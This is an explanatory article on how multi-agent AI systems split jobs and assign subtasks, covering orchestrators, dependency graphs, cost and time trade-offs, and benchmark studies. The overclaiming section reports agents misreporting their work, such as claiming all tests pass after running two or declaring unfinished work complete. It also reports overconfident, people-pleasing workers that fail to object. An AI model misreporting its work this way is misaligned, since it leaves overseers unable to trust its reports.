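# How cooperating AI agents split a job and assign the parts

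## Agents, subtasks and the ways work is assigned

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one job together. A person or program has to divide the job, choose an agent for each part and judge whether the agent was fit for it. Choosing the agent for each part is called task allocation, or allocation. Computer scientists have studied it for more than forty years. Language models have changed it by letting candidate agents describe their own abilities in fluent English, though the descriptions are not always true.

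### Agents, orchestrators and workers

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer runs it in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, for instance to open a file, run a command or search the web. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit on time or cost. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model).

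An orchestrator is the agent or program that divides a job and hands out its parts. Each part is a subtask, with its own inputs and result, and the agent that carries it out is a worker. Products may call an orchestrator a lead, a root agent or a coordinator, and a worker a subagent or a teammate. Sometimes the names mark a real difference. In Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a subagent ends after finishing one bounded subtask, while a teammate keeps running across many assignments and becomes familiar with its part of the work.

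The orchestrator and workers are often copies of the same model. In the multi-agent mode of OpenAI's programming interface, for example, the subagents share the main agent's model and tools, so workers differ mostly in their instructions and what they have read so far. Other set-ups mix models. One example in OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, has a smaller model look things up in documentation and a larger one review code. Differences in what each worker can do matter much more in a mixed team.

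### Why one agent hands work to another

Adding a second worker can help even when it is a copy of the same model, partly because each worker has its own context, the text a model can use at a given moment. A model can take in only so much text, and its answers can get worse before it reaches the limit, as irrelevant material builds up. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* gives the example of a customer support agent that has to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the context, and almost none of it helps with the diagnosis. A separate worker can read the history and pass back the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.

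Workers can also run at the same time. OpenAI lists faster execution first among the benefits, whereas Anthropic considers thoroughness the main gain, because several agents cover more ground than one. Anthropic says the whole system often takes longer than a single agent would, because the total computation grows so much. Both companies recommend parallel work only where the subtasks are largely independent.

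Tools and permissions also affect how work is divided. According to Anthropic, an agent with too many tools, often 20 or more, struggles to choose the right one, and several workers with eight or ten tools each may do better. A worker that only has to find things doesn't need permission to change them. Codex lets a developer mark such a worker as read-only, which limits the damage it can do by mistake.

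### One job from request to merged result

Suppose a company runs four services that use the same library to handle logins: a web shop, the server behind a mobile app, an admin panel and a nightly billing program. A new version of the library changes how programs check whether a user's session is still valid, and a developer asks a coding agent to move all four services to it. This example resembles one Anthropic uses to explain teams of agents, in which each worker migrates one service of a large codebase to a new framework.

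The agent that receives the request becomes the orchestrator, and it first has to decide whether and where to **split** the job. A search of the code turns up the old library in all four services and in one configuration file that they share. The orchestrator divides the job by service, so each worker changes one service together with its tests. It keeps the shared configuration file for itself, because two workers that edit the same file can overwrite each other's changes. Anthropic advises against dividing by type of work, such as giving one worker all the edits, another all the tests and a third the review, because every handover loses some of the reasons behind earlier choices. In one of its experiments, agents working as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the actual work.

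Next it has to **describe** the subtasks and the candidates. For the admin panel, the description might give the folder, the relevant changes in the new library, the command that runs the tests and what counts as finished. Omissions matter because a worker may not know what the lead knows. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a new teammate in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, loads the project's standing instructions and receives a prompt from the lead, but does not see the lead's earlier conversation. If the developer said an hour ago that the admin panel must keep working in one old browser, and the lead leaves this out of the prompt, the worker has no way to know it.

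Candidate agents also need descriptions. In Codex, each custom worker has a name, a set of instructions and a few lines on when to use it. Agents from different companies can publish an agent card, a machine-readable file that lists their skills. These descriptions are capability claims, which are statements by or about an agent of what it can do. An agent's stated chance of success is also a capability claim.

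Once the subtasks have descriptions, the orchestrator can **assign** them. The worker that has just finished the web shop may be the best choice for the admin panel if the two services share code. The worker also needs permission to change certain files and run certain commands. It can then **do** the work by editing the service, running its tests, and reporting either a result or an obstacle. For example, the new library may no longer have a feature that the billing program relies on.

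When a worker reports success, the orchestrator still has to **check** the result. It can run each service's own tests or have a separate agent run them. It also needs to test the four services together, since each may pass alone and still reject sessions that another has created. Checking agents make mistakes too. According to Anthropic, the most significant is declaring success after seeing only one or two tests pass. If the billing program fails, the orchestrator can send the subtask back, give it to another worker or take it over itself. Once everything passes, it merges the changes into the main codebase.

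The last decision is what to **record**. An allocation record for the billing subtask would list the candidates, their claims, the worker chosen, the permissions it received and the outcome. If nightly billing breaks a month later, the developer can use the record to find out whether the orchestrator picked the wrong worker or gave the right worker a poor description.

### Three ways to assign

In the login job, the orchestrator acts as a central planner and matches subtasks to workers. The alternative is self-assignment, in which workers either pick subtasks from a shared list or bid for them. In Claude Code's agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default, a lead can assign a task explicitly, or a teammate that has finished one can pick the next task that is free and not waiting on other work. In bidding, the orchestrator announces a subtask, the workers state what they offer,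 and the orchestrator accepts the best offer, as in the Contract Net Protocol of 1980.

The importance of a worker's claims about its own ability depends on how work is assigned. A central planner can ignore these claims and rely on what it has seen of the workers. Claude Code's picking rule is based on availability, so a worker's fitness for the task has little effect unless someone adds a check. Bidding is decided on the claims themselves, so a worker that overstates its ability can win work from a better one that claims less.

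Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) conclude in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, that central registries of agents' skills and past completion rates are unlikely to scale. They prefer decentralised markets in which agents bid for work and back up the skills they claim with digital certificates. Their argument concerns very large networks of agents with different owners, and a developer with four worker agents on one codebase has little need for a market.

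### Ability, authority and the cost of failure

If a worker replies that it can handle the admin panel, an orchestrator could take this to mean that the worker has the skill, that it has permission, or that little will go wrong if it is mistaken. These are separate claims, and good evidence for one is almost no evidence for the others.

A worker's ability to do a subtask depends on its model, tools and context. The best evidence of that ability is how well it has done on similar work.

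An agent has the authority to do a subtask only if someone entitled to grant that authority has done so, whatever the agent's record of past success. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes a system of digital identities for agents, distinguishes ownership, which binds an agent to a responsible human, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In its example, an owner lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The right then expires, although the agent is presumably still just as good at trading.

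Current coding tools often pass the orchestrator's authority down to other agents regardless of what the subtask requires. This is convenient, but it means that an agent assigned to read one folder may have access to much more. In OpenAI's hosted agent sessions, subagents inherit the developer's configured connections to outside tools, along with the credentials and allowed tools for those connections. Claude Code's teammates start, with one exception, in the lead's permission mode, and if the user has told the lead to skip permission checks, the teammates skip them too. The user can change a teammate's mode later but cannot set separate modes at the start.

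The same tools set some limits. In Claude Code, an agent cannot consent on the user's behalf, and a teammate that is refused an action cannot get around the refusal by asking another teammate to do it. When Codex runs with no one present to approve actions, an action that needs new approval fails, and the error goes back to the parent agent.

In the login job, a worker's permissions may not match its abilities. A worker may know how to reset the test database but lack permission, in which case its attempt is refused and the orchestrator finds out at once. A worker may also have full permission to edit the billing program but misunderstand how billing works. Nothing then stops it from making a mistake, which is found only if the later check is good enough to catch it. This second mismatch seems more worrying because inherited permissions so easily create it.

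The consequences of a failure depend more on the subtask than on the worker. Tomašev and colleagues name two relevant properties of a subtask, reversibility and verifiability. An agent can redraft an email, but it cannot unsend one or easily restore a deleted database, so irreversible steps call for tighter limits on authority. If a test or a mathematical proof can settle whether the result is right, an orchestrator can use a worker that it does not much trust. Open-ended research is harder to check, so it needs either a trusted worker or intensive supervision.

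An edit to the admin panel on a separate copy of the code scores well on both counts. A script that converts every stored session in the live database does not, because a fault in it could lock out customers before anyone notices. It might therefore be sensible to give the edit to a worker with a 90% chance of success, but reckless to give that worker the script.

### Overclaiming and calibration

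Overclaiming means claiming more ability or more finished work than the facts support, whether by mistake or to deceive. A worker overclaims if it reports that all the tests pass when it ran only two of them. So does a lead that declares the team's work complete while tasks remain open, which Anthropic lists as a known problem with Claude Code's agent teams.

Calibration applies to claims stated as probabilities. If a worker gives itself an 80% chance on each of 100 subtasks, it is well calibrated if it completes about 80 and overconfident if it completes only 50. An orchestrator needs a run of results to judge this, because a single failure at a stated 80% is consistent with either. Tomašev and colleagues cite several earlier studies for the view that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are factually wrong.

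The orchestrator can also cause errors. The same paper points out that a capable orchestrator may overestimate a weaker worker and give it a subtask it can't do. The worker may then fail to object, because language models tend to follow instructions and to please whoever gives them. If the orchestrator treats silent acceptance as a sign of ability, it is relying on a judgment the worker never made. The orchestrator must also judge its own ability well, since it can always keep the subtask.

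### From distributed problem solving to coding tools

The field of distributed problem solving emerged around 1980. Its researchers studied networks of computers in which no single machine had enough information to solve the whole problem, and how to divide a problem, distribute the parts and combine the results. Communication was slow compared with computation, so they favoured large parts that needed few messages between machines. The Contract Net Protocol dates from this period. Robotics researchers later studied how to match tasks to robots, such as which robot should inspect which site, and called this multi-robot task allocation. A robot can often calculate how far it must travel for a task or how much battery charge it will use, but a language-model agent asked to repair a billing program has no comparable figure available.

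Research on teams of language-model agents picked up in 2023 with systems such as CAMEL, in which agents play assigned roles and talk to each other in ordinary language. By August 2025 the idea had reached commercial products. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) described Claude's research feature, whose agents search for different things in parallel, and Claude Code, which could already pass subtasks to subagents. It also described xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents don't divide the work but all attempt the same task to get a more reliable answer. Developers still made many of the decisions about how agents worked together. The prompt for Claude's research feature specified the roles of particular agents and even how many to start. Epoch AI expected such detailed instructions to become less common as companies trained models to make these choices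 themselves.

Subagents became ordinary in coding within a year. OpenAI released them to all Codex users on 16 March 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) observed that day that coding agents now widely supported them. In May, Codex still started subagents only when a user explicitly asked for them. By September, OpenAI offered a setting called Ultra, in which ChatGPT can decide for itself to delegate if parallel agents would make the work markedly faster or better. At most other settings, the user still has to ask.

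## Deciding whether to split the job at all

A single agent is the natural starting point for any job because it doesn't have to hand over work or explain its findings to another agent. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes companies that spent months building elaborate teams of agents, then got equivalent results by improving one agent's prompt. An orchestrator, or the developer who sets one up, therefore needs a definite reason to expect several agents to do better.

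### Four questions to ask before splitting

Whether to split a job usually depends on whether its parts are independent, whether it exceeds one agent's context, whether the parts need different tools or permissions, and whether the gain from splitting outweighs the work of coordinating the agents.

Two parts of a job are independent if an agent can finish one without knowing how the other is going. In Anthropic's example, research on market trends in Asia is independent of research on trends in Europe. The two halves of a web application are also independent once a developer has settled the interface between them. Planning, writing and testing a single feature are not independent, so one agent should usually do all three.

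Even if nothing runs in parallel, a job may be worth splitting because it can outgrow one agent's context. Anthropic considers a separate worker most useful when a subtask brings in more than 1,000 tokens and the main agent needs few of them. This reason for splitting is getting weaker, because agents can now keep track of much longer jobs by compressing the earlier part of their own context (compaction).

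When an agent has too many tools, Anthropic suggests trying tool search before splitting the job. With tool search, the agent looks up a tool's description when it needs it instead of loading every description at the start, which Anthropic says can cut token use by up to 85%. The need to limit permissions is a better reason to split, because tool search doesn't restrict what an agent may do.

The last question needs an estimate of both time and money.

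### Estimating the time

Suppose a job takes one agent 10 hours. Four of those hours are for steps that must run in sequence, and the other six are for independent parts that six agents can share equally. With six agents, the sequential steps still take four hours and the shared parts take one. If dividing the job, briefing the agents and merging their results takes another hour, the total is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 hours, well above the 1.7 hours you would get by dividing 10 hours by six agents.

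In general, the time with *n* agents is

*T*(*n*) = *s* + *p*/*n* + *c*(*n*),

where *s* is the sequential work, *p* is the work that agents can share and *c*(*n*) is the time they spend on coordination. Without the last term, this is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists have used since the 1960s to estimate how much time extra processors can save. In the example, no number of agents can bring the job below four hours.

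Coordination usually takes longer as the team grows. If it takes 10 minutes per agent, the job takes 6.5 hours with three agents, 6 hours with six, and 6.5 hours again with twelve. Going from six agents to twelve shortens the work by half an hour but adds an hour of coordination.

The formula is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that the shared parts are equally long, but the orchestrator often has to wait for the slowest worker. In the research system Anthropic described in June 2025, the lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish, so one slow search could hold up everything. The formula also assumes that every part succeeds the first time, which becomes less likely as the number of parts grows.

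### Estimating the tokens

Developers usually pay for models by the token, so splitting a job among agents usually costs more. Anthropic found that its multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Teams use more tokens because several agents often have to read the same material, and because agents exchange messages and write summaries whenever they hand over work.

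Anthropic's earlier *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. A team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, which fits the range above.

The same account reports that the extra tokens can improve results. A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American companies. The team divided this into smaller searches and found the answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

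It is less clear how much of the gain came from dividing the work. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. It concluded that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem. A better model can have a similar effect, as switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

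Anthropic also reported that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, compared with an early version of the same system that ran its searches one after another. Because the comparison wasn't with a single agent, the figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's later warning that teams often take longer than one agent working alone. Part of the speedup came from letting each subagent use several tools at once, which a single agent can do too.

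Teams of agents seem to add less when the models are more recent. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that subagents improved the BrowseComp results of Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.8% over its best single-agent runs. This isn't directly comparable with the 2025 figure of 90.2%, because the test and the models are different, but a developer today should not expect a gain as large as the earlier one.

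Orchestrators do not always make this decision well on their own. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, so the company added rules to the lead agent's prompt: one agent for simple fact-finding, two to four for a direct comparison, and more than ten only for complex research with clearly divided responsibilities.

### A search for software vulnerabilities

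Searching software for security flaws is a good job to split, because an agent that misses a flaw in one file doesn't hinder an agent working on another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of organising such a search.

In one setup, independent agents each examined an assigned part of the code and did not communicate. In another, 45 agents received the same prompt to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine, and they could coordinate on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported vulnerability was real and new.

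With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 10 vulnerabilities per million tokens compared with 3, which looks like a threefold advantage for coordination.

However, Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in each project's core directories, while the coordinating agents could look anywhere. The coordinating agents made about half of their finds elsewhere. They made about 133 in the core directories, or 5 per million tokens. This rate is conservative because it includes the tokens they spent searching outside those directories. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this basis.

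Most of the apparent advantage therefore seems to come from the freedom to search where vulnerabilities were easiest to find. That freedom doesn't require 45 agents that talk to each other. A fairer test would give the independent agents the same freedom and the same 27 million tokens. Coordination may still have helped in ways this comparison can't isolate, since the agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability. Anthropic expects such teams to outperform uncoordinated search in future.

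The coordinating agents found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, even though they used four times as many tokens. Neither group came close to finding every vulnerability in the code, so a company that wants to find as many as possible has a reason to use both methods.

These results apply to work with almost no dependencies. When Anthropic asked similar groups of agents to build a computer game, where one agent's code had to work with another's, the games were consistently poor.

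### Comparing teams with equal budgets

A team may do better than one agent because it divided the work well or because it used more computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and total budget of reasoning tokens. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of test tasks.

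One study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. A centralised team has an orchestrator that checks the workers' results before combining them. In an independent team, the workers never communicate, and a program simply joins their outputs. The members of a decentralised team debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets workers exchange some messages directly.

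The table gives the single agents' average success rate and the relative change with two of the team structures. In financial analysis, for example, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1% with a centralised team, a relative increase of 80.8%.

| Test | Type of task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
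| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software problems | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work on a command line | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Across all the tests and team structures, teams performed about the same as a single agent, with an average change of −0.3%. But the results depended so much on the task that this average is little help in choosing a team. Decentralised teams did best on web research, where they improved on the single agent by 9.2%, and on office tasks, where they improved on it by 5.6%.

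The researchers' records of individual runs show why the results for finance and Minecraft differed so much. In finance, one worker could study the news about a company, another its official filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent going through the same sources in turn covered less of each. To make a wall in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, move the materials into place and craft the item. The centralised team assigned one worker to the recipe and another to the inventory, but the recipe took a single search and every worker could already see the inventory, so only the third worker did anything necessary.

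With a fixed budget, every message between agents leaves fewer tokens for the task. Single agents took an average of 7 turns to finish, centralised teams 28 and hybrid teams 44. Success per token was about three times higher for a single agent than for a centralised team. The teams' gains on financial tasks are more impressive because they didn't come from using more tokens. But because the budgets were equal, the study provides little evidence about what happens when a developer is willing to pay ten times as much for a better answer, which is the situation Anthropic's research system was built for.

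### How far to trust the 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also offer the rule of thumb that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. An agent that already does well leaves little room for improvement, while the coordination overhead stays the same.

The figure comes from a regression, a formula that the researchers fitted to all 260 results. In this formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

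0.040 − 0.236*P*,

where *P* is the single agent's success rate on a standardised scale. The effect reaches zero when *P* is 0.040/0.236, or 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%.

I would not put much weight on the exact number.

The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could no longer treat the 0.236 as confirmed once they allowed for the similarity between results on the same test. Their results still supported the simpler finding that tasks which are easy for a single agent are also easy for a team.

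The rule has some separate support, since it gave the right answer in 94% of 16 combinations of model and test on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But a team doesn't always help when a single agent's success rate is low. On Terminal-Bench, single agents succeeded only 34.4% of the time, well below the threshold, and centralised teams did worse. Whether the task divides into independent parts seems to matter more than how hard it is.

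The full formula picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations the researchers had held back, compared with 20% for a random choice. However, those combinations came from the same six tests, and the formula was much worse at predicting success rates on a new type of task. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench also used only 20 tasks per combination, so a difference of a few per cent on either could easily be chance. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. If the 45% rule is roughly right, newer models will have made splitting pointless for some of these tasks, though people will also give those models harder tasks.

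### How many agents

Even when a job is worth splitting, it may not be worth splitting among many agents. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. They extrapolate to about 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten. They conclude that on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once the team grows beyond three or four. The limit varies with the model, though. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

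*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examines a related question in teams of agents that build web applications. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to around eight agents, then rose. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, so a team of eight still used more tokens than a smaller one. For example, eight agents that each use half as many tokens as a single agent use four times as many in total. The result is about token use rather than success rates, so it neither confirms nor refutes the findings of Kim and colleagues.

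### One agent with more skills

Some developers have argued that people are too quick to use teams of agents. Graham Neubig did so in 2024 in *Don't sleep on single-agent systems*, a post for OpenHands, which develops an open-source coding agent. Cognition, which also makes coding agents, followed in 2025 with *Don't build multi-agents*.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advised developers to consider folding subagents back into the main agent. According to Cornelißen's summary in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), many companies build systems that resemble their organisation chart, with one subagent for invoices, one for shipping and one for returns, each built by a different department. The alternative is one agent that loads tools and specialist knowledge, packaged as "skills", only when it needs them. An agent asked about a return would load the returns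 skill. If the customer then asks about the invoice, the agent can load the invoice skill too without losing track of the conversation.

According to Cornelißen, Anthropic found that this design often gave better results in its customers' projects than either a team of subagents or a single agent with one enormous prompt. It was also usually cheaper and faster, and one customer measured it at roughly twice the speed of its previous multi-agent system. Cornelißen also describes problems that come from the people building the agents and have little to do with the models. Departments build overlapping subagents with no clear owner, or add rules to a shared prompt until the rules contradict each other. Each department tests its own subagent, and nobody measures whether the customer gets the right answer.

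This evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment because Anthropic does not name the customers, and companies that ask for help with a multi-agent system are more likely to have one that works badly. But the advice agrees with Kim and colleagues' results on office tasks, where a centralised team did slightly worse than a single agent. Anthropic also recommends the design that uses fewer tokens even though it sells tokens.

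### Work that still needs separate agents

Skills and tool search give one agent enough knowledge and tools, but they do not help it read a thousand documents faster or keep those documents out of its context afterward. A search that covers many documents but has a short answer is therefore still a good reason to use several agents, as in the financial analysis and the board-member search.

Some jobs also benefit from having agents examine the same material separately. Anthropic gives the example of reviewing a proposed change to a program. One subagent can look for security flaws, another can check that the tests cover the change, and others can examine its style and its fit with the rest of the code. Each check needs different background and produces a clear result. But a security flaw may matter to the agent examining the overall design, and that agent will learn of it only if the orchestrator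 reports it.

Permissions are the reason least likely to disappear as models improve, because even a very capable agent can make a mistake.

In the login job, a single agent could probably move all four services to the new library one after another. It would need only one briefing, and it could use what it learned from the web shop when it moved the admin panel. Four agents make sense if the services are large or the developer needs the change today. Even if one agent could do the whole job, there is a good case for a separate agent to handle the script that converts stored sessions in the live database, because the script needs access that an agent editing the admin panel should not have.

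## Splitting the job into subtasks

An orchestrator that splits a job has to decide where and when to divide it. It can plan the whole split before any worker starts, or give one worker the whole job and divide only what that worker fails to do.

### Planning the split in advance

To plan a split, the orchestrator lists the subtasks and maps which ones depend on others in a dependency graph. In *GAP* (2025), a planning method for agents that use several tools at once, an arrow from one subtask to another means that the second needs the first one's output. The arrows must not form a loop, because the workers on those subtasks would wait for each other forever.

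In the login job, the four services depend on the shared configuration file, and the joint test depends on all four services. Suppose the configuration takes 1 hour, the web shop 3, the mobile server 2, the admin panel 1, billing 4 and the joint test 1. One agent would need 12 hours. Four agents would need 6, because the longest chain of dependent subtasks (the configuration, billing and the joint test) takes 6 hours. Three agents would also need 6, since one can do both the web shop and the admin panel while another does billing.

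Some dependencies are easy to miss. *HyperAgent* (2026) separates data dependencies, where one subtask needs another's output, from effect dependencies, where one subtask needs a change that another has made. For example, the joint test might need an empty test database, even though the worker that empties it sends no output to the test.

An orchestrator usually gets the graph by asking a language model for it. *AdaptOrch* (2026) prompts the model for a description of each subtask, the inputs it needs from other subtasks, its likely size in tokens, and how much context it shares with the subtasks it depends on, from "none" to "critical". If two subtasks share critical context, it may be better to give both to one worker. It also helps to have only one agent do the splitting, because agents that break down a problem independently often produce overlapping subtasks, according to *D3MAS* (2025).

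### Finding the best place to cut

A good split requires little communication between workers. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea by representing an agent's run as a graph of steps. One step depends on an earlier one if the agent would choose a significantly worse action without the earlier step in its context. A bridge edge is a dependency that is the only link between two parts of the graph. If the orchestrator splits the job there, one worker needs to pass only one piece of information to the other.

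Cutting at a bridge edge also reduces how much context the agents reread. An agent rereads its earlier steps each time it acts, so a run of *T* equally long steps requires *T*(*T* − 1)/2 rereadings, or 4,950 for 100 steps. If two workers take 50 steps each, the number falls to 1,225 per worker. The second worker also rereads the one result it received, at most 50 times, which brings the total to about 2,500. The saving is smaller if the agent compresses its context as it goes.

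Nobody knows the true graph until the job is finished, so Yuan and colleagues built SAIGE, which predicts bridge edges during the work. When SAIGE predicts one, the main agent starts a subagent for the part of the job beyond that edge and waits for the result. The subagent looks up earlier results only when it needs them. Because the main agent waits, any benefit comes from shorter contexts rather than parallel work.

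The table shows scores for teams of up to four agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column shows the range of scores for three other ways of organising a team.

| Test | Type of task | Single agent | SAIGE | Other teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Work on a command line | 77.1 | 75.1 | 69.1–73.1 |
| NL2Repo | Writing a whole codebase | 54.1 | 53.3 | 45.4–52.3 |
| Deep Research Bench II | Research reports | 52.8 | 55.7 | 50.9–54.2 |
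| AgentIF-OneDay | Everyday tasks | 62.3 | 74.4 | 62.8–67.2 |

Splitting the job hurt performance on the two coding tests, where steps depend closely on each other, and mostly helped with research and everyday tasks. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with older models. Splitting in the wrong place seems to do more harm than missing a good place to split, because a subagent may wait for information that never arrives.

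The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes systems that fix the graph before work begins, such as HuggingGPT, from later ones that revise it as results come in, such as TDAG and Flow. Revision seems to help a little. In tests by Yuan and colleagues using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graphs that grew during the work scored 71.8 on the everyday tasks, compared with 68.9 for fixed graphs. On research reports, where the jobs resemble each other more, the scores were almost equal.

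They also conclude that a fixed graph works poorly with larger teams, but their figures don't show this. When the team went from four agents to six, the fixed graph lost 7.9 points on the everyday tasks and the growing graph lost 7.8.

### Splitting only when a worker fails

It is hard to know in advance which subtasks will be too difficult. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, avoid the problem by letting the worker try first:

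1. The worker attempts the whole task and reports whether it succeeded.
2. If it reports failure, a planner divides the task into a few steps, usually three to five. It joins them with AND if all of them must succeed, or with OR if any one will do.
3. Each step goes through the same procedure, down to a maximum depth.

In one example, a worker agent has to put a clean mug on a desk in a simulated house. If it fails, the planner divides the task into finding a mug, cleaning it, and putting it on the desk, all of which must succeed. The planner splits the first step further only if the worker can't find a mug. The new subtasks are to look on the countertop, in a cabinet, or in a drawer, and only one of them has to succeed.

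With GPT-3.5, splitting on failure completed 52% of tasks in a crafting game, compared with 27% for a plan fixed in advance and 19% for the worker alone. In a simulated online shop, splitting on failure reached 44%, while the fixed plan did worse than no plan (17% against 32%). However, the fixed plans often used fewer model calls because they could not continue after a failed step.

GPT-3.5 needed this help more than a current model would. In Yuan and colleagues' 2026 experiments, letting subagents start their own subagents lowered the score on everyday tasks from 71.8 to 66.4.

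The method also relies on the worker to recognise its own failures. In the online shop, workers reported a success rate more than 30 percentage points above the true one, so the procedure often stopped when the task needed further splitting. A test that doesn't depend on the worker's opinion would be a better way to decide when to split.

A failed attempt can also do damage. An agent can try editing the admin panel and discard the edit if it fails, but it shouldn't try converting the live session database just to find out whether it can.

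### Hierarchical task networks

Planning researchers have broken tasks into smaller ones since the 1970s, using hierarchical task networks (HTNs). An HTN contains primitive tasks, which a program or robot can carry out directly, and compound tasks, which it must first break down.

Methods are the rules for breaking down a compound task. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) defines a method by the compound task it applies to, the preconditions that must hold and a sequence of subtasks. The planner starts with a list of tasks and a description of the current situation. It picks a compound task, finds a method whose preconditions hold and replaces the task with that method's subtasks. It repeats this until only primitive tasks remain.

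For the compound task "move a service to the new library", an expert might write two methods. The first is for a service that has tests, and its subtasks are to edit the code and run the tests. The second is for a service without tests, and its first subtask is to write some while the old library still works. For a billing program without tests, the planner would have to choose the second method.

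A language model that splits the same job might leave out the tests, because nothing forces it to check a precondition. But it can split jobs that nobody has written methods for. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) lists the time it takes to write an HTN's rules as a problem with the approach. Prasad and colleagues see their method as part of this tradition, with the model's general knowledge replacing a library of plans.

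### Agent-Oriented Planning

A language model's first attempt at splitting a job is often faulty. *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) sets three requirements for a good split and presents a system that revises splits that don't meet them.

The first requirement is solvability, which means that at least one available agent can complete each subtask on its own. In one example, a search agent finds only copper's melting point when it looks up tin and copper together, but finds both when it searches for each metal separately. The second is completeness, which means that the subtasks together contain all the essential information in the request. If the request is about planes that carry 300 passengers, at least one subtask has to mention that number. The third is non-redundancy, which rules out duplicate and irrelevant subtasks.

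The orchestrator first drafts a split and suggests an agent for each subtask. A reward model, which is a small neural network, then predicts how well that agent would do. To train it, Li and colleagues had agents carry out many subtasks and had a language model score the responses for correctness, relevance and completeness. The network learned to predict the combined score, which ranges from 0 to 8, using the text of the subtask and a description of the agent. The orchestrator can therefore compare agents without running all of them.

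What happens next depends on the prediction:

- If the score is high, the suggested assignment stands. If it is low, the reward model scores the other agents too and picks the best.
- If even the best agent scores very low, the orchestrator replans the subtask.
- If the best score is middling, the system looks for a similar subtask among those that the agents have completed before. If it finds one, the wording is probably at fault, and the orchestrator rewrites the subtask to resemble the earlier one. If it finds none, the subtask is probably too complex, and the orchestrator divides it further.

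Another language model, the detector, lists the important facts in the request and checks that they all appear in the subtasks. It also looks for duplicates. Li and colleagues added the detector because, with instructions alone, more than 15% of splits were still incomplete or redundant. When the system answers a request successfully, it adds the subtasks to the agents' records as examples for later decisions.

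They tested the system with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 292 questions that require both searching and calculation.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Split without revision | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o answering directly | 33.3% |
| HUSKY, an earlier system | 39.6% |
| Agent-Oriented Planning | 43.7% |
| The same without the reward model | 38.7% |
| The same without the detector | 36.6% |

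The unrevised split did slightly worse than no split at all. Removing Agent-Oriented Planning's detector did more harm than removing its reward model. A language model judged 82% of GPT-4o's own splits complete and 99% free of redundancy, so losing information seems to have been a much bigger problem than duplicating work. With Agent-Oriented Planning, 97% were complete.

The lead over HUSKY is only 12 questions, so chance could explain part of it. The comparison with GPT-4o alone is also a little unfair, because the team had a search engine and could run code. The system used about 14 times as many tokens as GPT-4o alone and took six times as long. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes in its first draft, leaving less for the revisions to fix.

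### Google DeepMind's delegation framework

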